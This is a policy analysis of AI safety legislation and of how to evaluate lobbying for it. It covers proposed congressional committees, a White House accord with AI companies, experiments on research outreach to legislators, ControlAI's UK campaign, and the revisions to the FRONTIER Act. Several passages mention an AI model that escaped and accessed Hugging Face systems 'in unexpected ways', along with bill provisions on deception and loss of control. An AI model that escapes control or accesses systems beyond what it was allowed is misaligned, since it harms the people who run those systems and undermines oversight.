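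Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, could model a joint committee on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which began work in 1946. That committee had the power to send bills to both chambers, which joint committees almost never have. But it became one of the nuclear industry's strongest supporters, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

A dedicated committee could hire specialists and give advocates one place to go. But its members would need months to hire staff and learn the subject, and Commerce and other committees would resist giving up jurisdiction. If it couldn't send bills to the floor, those committees would still have to approve its recommendations. In 2023 Schumer held nine closed forums on AI, which led to a policy roadmap but no general AI safety law. An advocacy group can support a select committee on the condition that Commerce doesn't wait for it. The group should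 ask that the committee have the power to report legislation, a deadline for doing so and a narrower list of subjects than Gallego's.

In the House, Representative Ted Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee to Democratic leaders. Whitesides, Beyer and Moran are launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus can't approve bills, but its member list will be a good place to find cosponsors.

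### The White House task force

While Congress has debated, the administration has made its own arrangements with the companies. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a nonbinding accord on AI safety. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC. The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, chairs it.

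On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on dates for the accord's commitments, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
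| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls are supposed to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is what happened to Hugging Face. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, even if the auditor hadn't yet checked any tests.

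#### Does executive action help or hurt a bill?

Some supporters of a statute fear that the accord will make Congress less willing to act. A member who dislikes regulation can now say that the companies already have auditors and that Congress should wait for the results. Recent history partly supports this fear. In July 2023 the Biden administration got seven AI companies to make voluntary safety commitments, and that October Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report some test results. Congress passed no law to make these duties permanent, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress might not have acted even without these measures, but the episode shows how easily a new president can undo such an arrangement.

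The other view is that the accord will make a statute easier to pass. Companies that have already hired auditors will find it harder to call legally required audits impractical, and the auditors will gain experience. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to releases. The best evidence for this view is California's SB 53, which succeeded partly because it stayed close to what leading companies already did.

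California's legislators were able to copy from safety frameworks that companies had already published, but Congress can't learn much from audits that stay secret. An advocate could therefore suggest that members write to the six companies in January to ask who audits them, what the auditors may examine and whether the companies will publish the findings. Sponsors could use good answers as a tested model for a bill, or cite refusals as a reason to make disclosure mandatory.

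Congress also has reason to protect government testers from political pressure. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This contact could help officials respond quickly to an emergency, but it could also lead testers to soften a finding about a company the president favors or be harsher on one he dislikes. A statute could require the center to send its findings to Congress and the White House at the same time, which would make interference harder to hide.

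## Judging whether lobbying changed anything

A group that spent 2026 lobbying for the FRONTIER Act has not secured a federal law. It may still have had an effect, because outside groups can change a bill long before anyone votes on it. But many meetings and friendly emails from staff don't prove that it did. To judge its effect, the group has to consider what Congress would have done without its lobbying.

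### A ladder of outcomes

The possible results form a rough ladder, from things a group largely controls to things it barely influences.

| Outcome | Where to look | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings held | The group's calendar | Offices meet people whose advice they never take |
| Staff views | Surveys, follow-up questions | Aides are polite and may not persuade the member |
| Bills introduced | Congress.gov | The sponsor may have planned the bill anyway, and most bills die |
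| Text changed | Successive versions of a bill | Other groups, party leaders and events may have pushed for the same change |
| Votes | Roll calls | Leaders decide whether there is a vote at all |
| Law enacted | The statute book | It happens rarely, and many groups claim credit |
| Company behavior | Audits, incidents, published frameworks | The company may have changed for its own reasons |

Meetings are easy to count but weak evidence of influence, because the lobbying group arranges them itself. The Center for AI Policy, for example, held 406 congressional meetings, but none of the bills it edited became law.

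Votes and statutes matter far more, but a small group can learn little from them about its own work. Saxena found eleven AI bills waiting for a House vote in September. A group that had greatly improved one of them would have scored zero on votes, the same as a group that had done nothing.

Company behavior is the hardest outcome to judge. The requirements in California's SB 53 are close to what leading developers already did, so a developer that complies may not have changed anything. An evaluator would need to know what the developer would have published without the law.

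### The Research-to-Policy Collaboration trial

Advocates tend to meet offices that already agree with them, so if those offices later sponsor good bills, the meetings may not be the reason. Choosing at random which offices to meet solves this problem, and one team has done this in Congress.

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration connects researchers with congressional staff who work on child and family policy. According to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, its pilot matched researchers with ten offices, which made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and analysis. In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, Crowley and Scott (2023) concluded that, despite these requests, the pilot had not shown any improvement in how Congress used research, so they ran a randomized trial.

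In 2019, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to either the program or a control group that received only publicly available research materials. They also randomly assigned 226 researchers to either the program or a conventional training course. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* reports the results.

In the program, a trained policy associate asked each office about its goals and what evidence it needed. The team then matched the office with researchers who knew the subject, trained those researchers to work with Congress, and arranged meetings. The researchers also answered the office's later requests for help, such as a fact sheet, testimony or comments on bill language. They were not allowed to lobby.

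The team surveyed staff again after an average of 6.4 months and examined the bills the offices introduced in the six months after the program began.

| Outcome | Program offices compared with control offices |
|---|---|
| Staff value research for understanding an issue | 7% higher (p = 0.04) |
| Staff value research for directly shaping policy | No clear difference (p = 0.77) |
| Staff value research for defending or attacking a proposal | No clear difference (p = 0.36) |
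| Office introduced a child or family bill with research language | 23.30% more offices |
| Office introduced a child or family bill without research language | 20.76% fewer offices |
| Office introduced any child or family bill | No difference |

The change in staff attitudes is modest. If the program did nothing, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time (p = 0.04). But the team tested three attitudes, and the chance that at least one of three independent tests falls below 0.05 by luck is about 14 percent.

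The 23.30 percent figure for bills refers to offices that introduced at least one bill with research language, not to an increase in the number of such bills. The two groups had shown no difference in the six months before the trial, which makes the program a more believable cause of the later difference.

The size of the effect is quite uncertain. Crowley and colleagues give no confidence interval for it in the main text, and they don't make clear whether 23.30 percent is a gap in percentage points or a relative increase. Across both groups, about 65 percent of offices introduced a bill with research language. The published percentages fit a sample of 92 offices. If each group had 46, a gap of 23 percentage points would mean roughly 77 percent against 54 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 42 points. A relative increase of 23 percent would mean roughly 72 percent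 against 58 percent, and the interval would include zero. These are rough calculations, and the team's own statistical models may give narrower ranges.

The trial also changed the researchers. Those in the program learned more about lobbying rules and kept up their contact with Congress. Those in the control group came to know less about the rules, saw less value in working with policymakers, and did less of it. This may be the most practical result for a nonprofit that runs a network of AI experts, since it suggests that experts become less involved in policy without support.

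The trial is only a rough guide to AI lobbying. All the offices had agreed to take part, and the program started from their needs rather than asking them to support a particular bill. An audit requirement for AI developers also has wealthy opponents, while few companies lose money when a bill on child abuse cites better research. The people who designed the program also evaluated it.

The measure is also limited because coders counted a bill as using research if, among other things, it called for a study. A bill that only asked an agency to study AI incidents would count as a success, while one that imposed a strict reporting duty but cited no research would not. The trial supports asking an office what it needs and answering well, but it provides no evidence that doing so gets bills passed.

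### Research emails to state legislators

Meetings are expensive, so some of the same researchers tested email. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive short research summaries and 1,016 to receive none (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*). Over 13 months, each legislator in the first group got up to 75 emails. Each email was sent in the name of the researcher who had written the summary, and legislators could reply to that researcher directly.

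The team then searched the legislators' social media for posts about COVID-19 that used research language. Legislators who got the emails wrote 24 percent more of these posts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 48 percent.

In absolute terms, the effect was small. Scott and colleagues estimate that the emails produced 789 extra posts, or about one for every four legislators on the list. If everyone received all 75 emails, that was nearly 290 emails per extra post. The posts also changed in kind. Legislators on the list used more technical and statistical terms, but they wrote 69 percent fewer posts about producing new research, going by the ratio in the results. (The abstract puts the drop at 31 percent, which appears to be a slip.)

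The study didn't check whether the posts were accurate or whether anyone voted differently. The pandemic also made legislators unusually interested in health research, so emails about AI audits may have less effect. But legislators in the two groups worked together and could share information, which would make the measured effect too small.

Each mailing to the list of 3,000 led to about two real exchanges, such as a request to meet or to testify. That is a tiny response, but writing one more fact sheet takes little work, and a single invitation to testify could make it worthwhile.

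Scott and colleagues also cite an experiment more relevant to lobbyists, in which legislators who received a nonpartisan technical briefing on a bill were 60 percent more likely to support it. This suggests that explaining a bill to legislators can help win their support, though they may trust an advocate with a request less than a neutral expert.

An AI group could in principle run its own trial by visiting a random selection of offices and counting cosponsors, but Congress is small. Suppose 5 percent of offices would cosponsor a bill without a visit and 12 percent would with one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the group would need about 245 offices in each half of the trial, or 490 in total, which is more than the whole House. Random trials are therefore better for testing common outcomes, such as whether an office answers an email.

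### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI asks legislators to sign a public statement, and a signature is a clearer result than a meeting. lgonza, a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community, co-wrote an assessment of ControlAI's work with the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures. The assessment isn't fully independent. It discloses that Torchbearer works with ControlAI, that some ControlAI staff founded the group, and that ControlAI commented on the draft.

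By May 5, 2026, after 16 months, 125 parliamentarians (about 94 a year) had signed a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. About three full-time advisers, who started with no contacts in Parliament, did most of the work. Of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5 percent signed.

The assessment compares this with eight other British campaigns and puts ControlAI's recruitment at or near the top. That is fair, though the ranking depends on the measure:

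| Campaign | Signatures a year | Parliamentary staff | Signatures a year per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 45 | 1 to 2 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 3 to 5 | 17 to 29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 118 | 10 to 20 | 6 to 12 |

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask gathered signatures faster than ControlAI but used many more people, and signing its parliamentary motion was a smaller commitment. Zero Hour may have done as well as ControlAI per staff member, with help from over 75,000 registered supporters. ControlAI had a harder subject than either, since few politicians had heard of superintelligence when it began. But ControlAI's figure covers only its first 16 months, while Zero Hour's is an average over more than five years, and campaigns may slow down after signing up the easiest supporters.

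A campaign can also collect signatures without changing the law. The Big Ask helped produce the Climate Change Act within three and a half years. ControlAI's supporters have held two debates in the House of Lords, and 11 members of the Commons backed an amendment to let ministers order an AI system or data center to shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers, while ControlAI had about one. Ministers largely decide which bills the government introduces, so 125 signatures from other parliamentarians may have less influence than one would expect from so many.

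Even simple counts of ControlAI's US briefings need checking. According to the assessment, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices over about nine months. ControlAI's own budget paper gives the same totals for five months. If the shorter period is right, the rate of briefings, which a donor would use to predict what more money could buy, is nearly twice as high.

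### Why most lobbying fails

Political scientists have also studied lobbying by picking issues and following them. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues examined 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington. About 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

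The main reason was the strength of the status quo. Existing policy usually reflects earlier bargains, and the groups that made those bargains are still around to defend them. Officials have time for only a few issues, so supporters of a change first have to get their attention. After that, opponents can block the change by winning at any one stage. Money matters less than one might expect, partly because rich and poor groups are often on the same side.

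When policy did change, it often changed a lot, because something had pushed officials to reconsider the whole subject. A group might therefore lobby well for years without any visible result and then see most of its proposals pass within months. An evaluator would call the group a failure based on the quiet years alone, but might give it too much credit based only on the last few months.

AI differs somewhat from the issues in the book because Congress has few existing compromises on frontier models to protect. But developers still have no federal duties by default, and companies that want to keep it that way need only prevent a vote.

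### Tracing changes in the FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925 has never had a vote, so the most anyone could have achieved is a change to its text. The versions to compare are the June discussion draft, the July bill and the November revision.

A change is good evidence of influence when a group asked for it beforehand, the new wording closely matches the request, someone who knows how the sponsors decided credits the group, and no other cause explains the change equally well. Few changes meet all four conditions.

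After the June draft, outside groups made these requests, among others:

- Bullock asked the sponsors to displace state law only on subjects where the bill created a federal duty. Bullock also wanted protection for whistleblowers who report a serious danger that breaks no law, and a clear way to make developers act on auditors' findings.
- Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the draft because it would have stopped states from passing even light rules on AI transparency and evaluation.
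- Tech Oversight objected to replacing "a state floor with a federal ceiling", as the Washington Examiner reported, and the Alliance for Secure AI wanted states to keep the lead.

The table shows how strong the evidence is that requests like these caused each change. "Unconfirmed" marks points that an advocate should check against Trahan's November summary and the full text.

| Provision | June draft | July bill | November revision | Evidence that comments caused the change |
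|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Unconfirmed | Weak |
| Registry | None | Large developers must register | Unconfirmed | Very weak |
| Near misses | Loss of control counts without harm, but deception isn't covered | Both count without harm | Unconfirmed | Weak |
| Assignment of evaluators | Developer hires its own | Developer still hires its own | Unconfirmed | No change in July to explain |
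| Corrective orders | No clear duty to act on findings | Emergency halts; other corrections left to regulation | Power to block dangerous models | Weak to moderate |
| State law | Development rules preempted for three years | Three subjects preempted permanently | Federal floor | Moderate for July, weak for November |
| Whistleblowers | Protected only if they report a violation of federal law | No protection | Unconfirmed | Request failed in July |

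#### State law

The strongest evidence that lobbying had an influence is the narrowing of the FRONTIER Act's preemption in July. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, the sponsors rewrote the bill in response to the group's criticism, and the new version "answered Public Knowledge's central concern". The group then endorsed it. An outsider can expect to find little more than this: a request, a matching change and a public reversal by the group that made the request.

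Others support this account. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Lori Trahan, the auditing group AVERI and Nathan Calvin of Encode both said that the sponsors had taken feedback seriously. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates".

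Sponsors and groups both gain from saying that comments made a difference, because sponsors want to look open-minded and groups want their donors to think they have influence. Obernolte said in a statement on the draft's release that public comments would help strengthen it (Roll Call, 2026), so it would have been surprising if the sponsors had later said that comments made no difference.

Party pressure could also explain why the preemption was narrowed. House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft within hours, so Trahan had reason to narrow the preemption even if no outside group had written to her. Many groups had made much the same complaint, so none can claim sole credit for the change. The sponsors also made the preemption permanent, which none of these critics had asked for, so they were evidently bargaining with other people too.

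The election and the loss of a Republican partner explain the timing of the November move to a federal floor much better than comments do. Critics had asked for a floor since June, and the sponsors refused it in July. The request stayed the same, but on November 3 voters gave Democrats control of the next Congress. Trahan then published a revision without Obernolte, the Republican partner, who had long wanted a single national rule. The comments may still have mattered, because they had made a floor a familiar option with supporters ready to defend it.

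#### Incident reports and the registry

Trahan's office says that feedback also sharpened the bill's reporting provisions, but that statement is too general to show who asked for 72 hours. New York and Illinois had already chosen that deadline. Replacing their laws with a 15-day rule would have slowed reporting in both states, so the sponsors had a good reason to shorten the deadline on their own.

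The Hugging Face attack is another possible cause. On July 23 Representative Erin Houchin said that the model had escaped "just this week". The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office has a file name dated July 21, and the bill's text is stamped July 22. Drafters can change a deadline in minutes, so the attack could explain the 72-hour deadline. It is much less likely to explain the registry, whose rules on ownership and fees must have taken longer to write.

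The sponsors apparently had no time to rebuild the bill around the attack. A month later, one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, was still trying to add a response to it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The rule that loss of control counts even without injury can't have been a response to the attack, because it was already in the June draft. The new provision on deception resembles one in California's SB 53, so the drafters may simply have copied it.

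None of the requests listed above mentioned a registry. New York and Illinois already required similar filings, and sponsors who planned to displace state rules had reason to match them.

The July bill also extended incident reporting requirements to some developers with little revenue. A policy blogger had complained about that gap only days earlier and was pleased to see it closed, but the drafters had almost certainly settled the matter before the complaint appeared. If the blogger had claimed credit, the dates would have made the claim look plausible to anyone who didn't know how long bills take to draft.

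#### Auditors and whistleblowers

Bullock reported that Trahan's office had signaled it was willing to fix the weak whistleblower protection and the lack of a clear way to enforce auditors' findings. This was a good sign by the usual standards of lobbying, and it is a useful test of how reliable such signs are.

The July bill partly addressed auditors' findings by providing for emergency halts, but it created no clear duty to correct ordinary problems. The halt power also has a plausible cause other than lobbying. In June, the administration used export controls against an Anthropic model, which gave members of Congress their own reason to set rules for such orders.

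The sponsors removed the whistleblower section altogether, the opposite of what Bullock wanted. They have not explained why in their public statements. One possibility is that employment protections would have sent the bill to a third House committee. A group that had recorded the office's friendly signal as a success in June would have had to remove that entry in July.

### Keeping better evidence

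Groups can make this tracing much easier by keeping dated copies of everything they send. Distinctive wording helps most. Many people might ask Congress to define "loss of control", but if a bill defined it as an AI system gaining access to a computer system "without a person having directed it to gain that access", a group that had proposed that phrase would have a strong claim to have influenced the bill. A group also needs a record of the requests that failed, because successes alone can't show whether it did better than chance.

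It also helps to ask the aide who handled the bill why a provision changed. Aides may be too polite to give a discouraging answer, so "Who else asked for this?" is a better question than "Did our comments help?"

The bills that sponsors reintroduce in January will be a good test. If the election explains all the changes, Democratic sponsors should toughen their bills on many points, whether or not anyone lobbied on them. If comments matter too, the points a group raised should change more often than similar points it didn't raise. Small drafting errors are especially useful for this comparison because party leaders and news events are unlikely to affect whether they get fixed. A group could list the faulty cross-references it reported and those it noticed too late to report, then check which ones the sponsors fixed.
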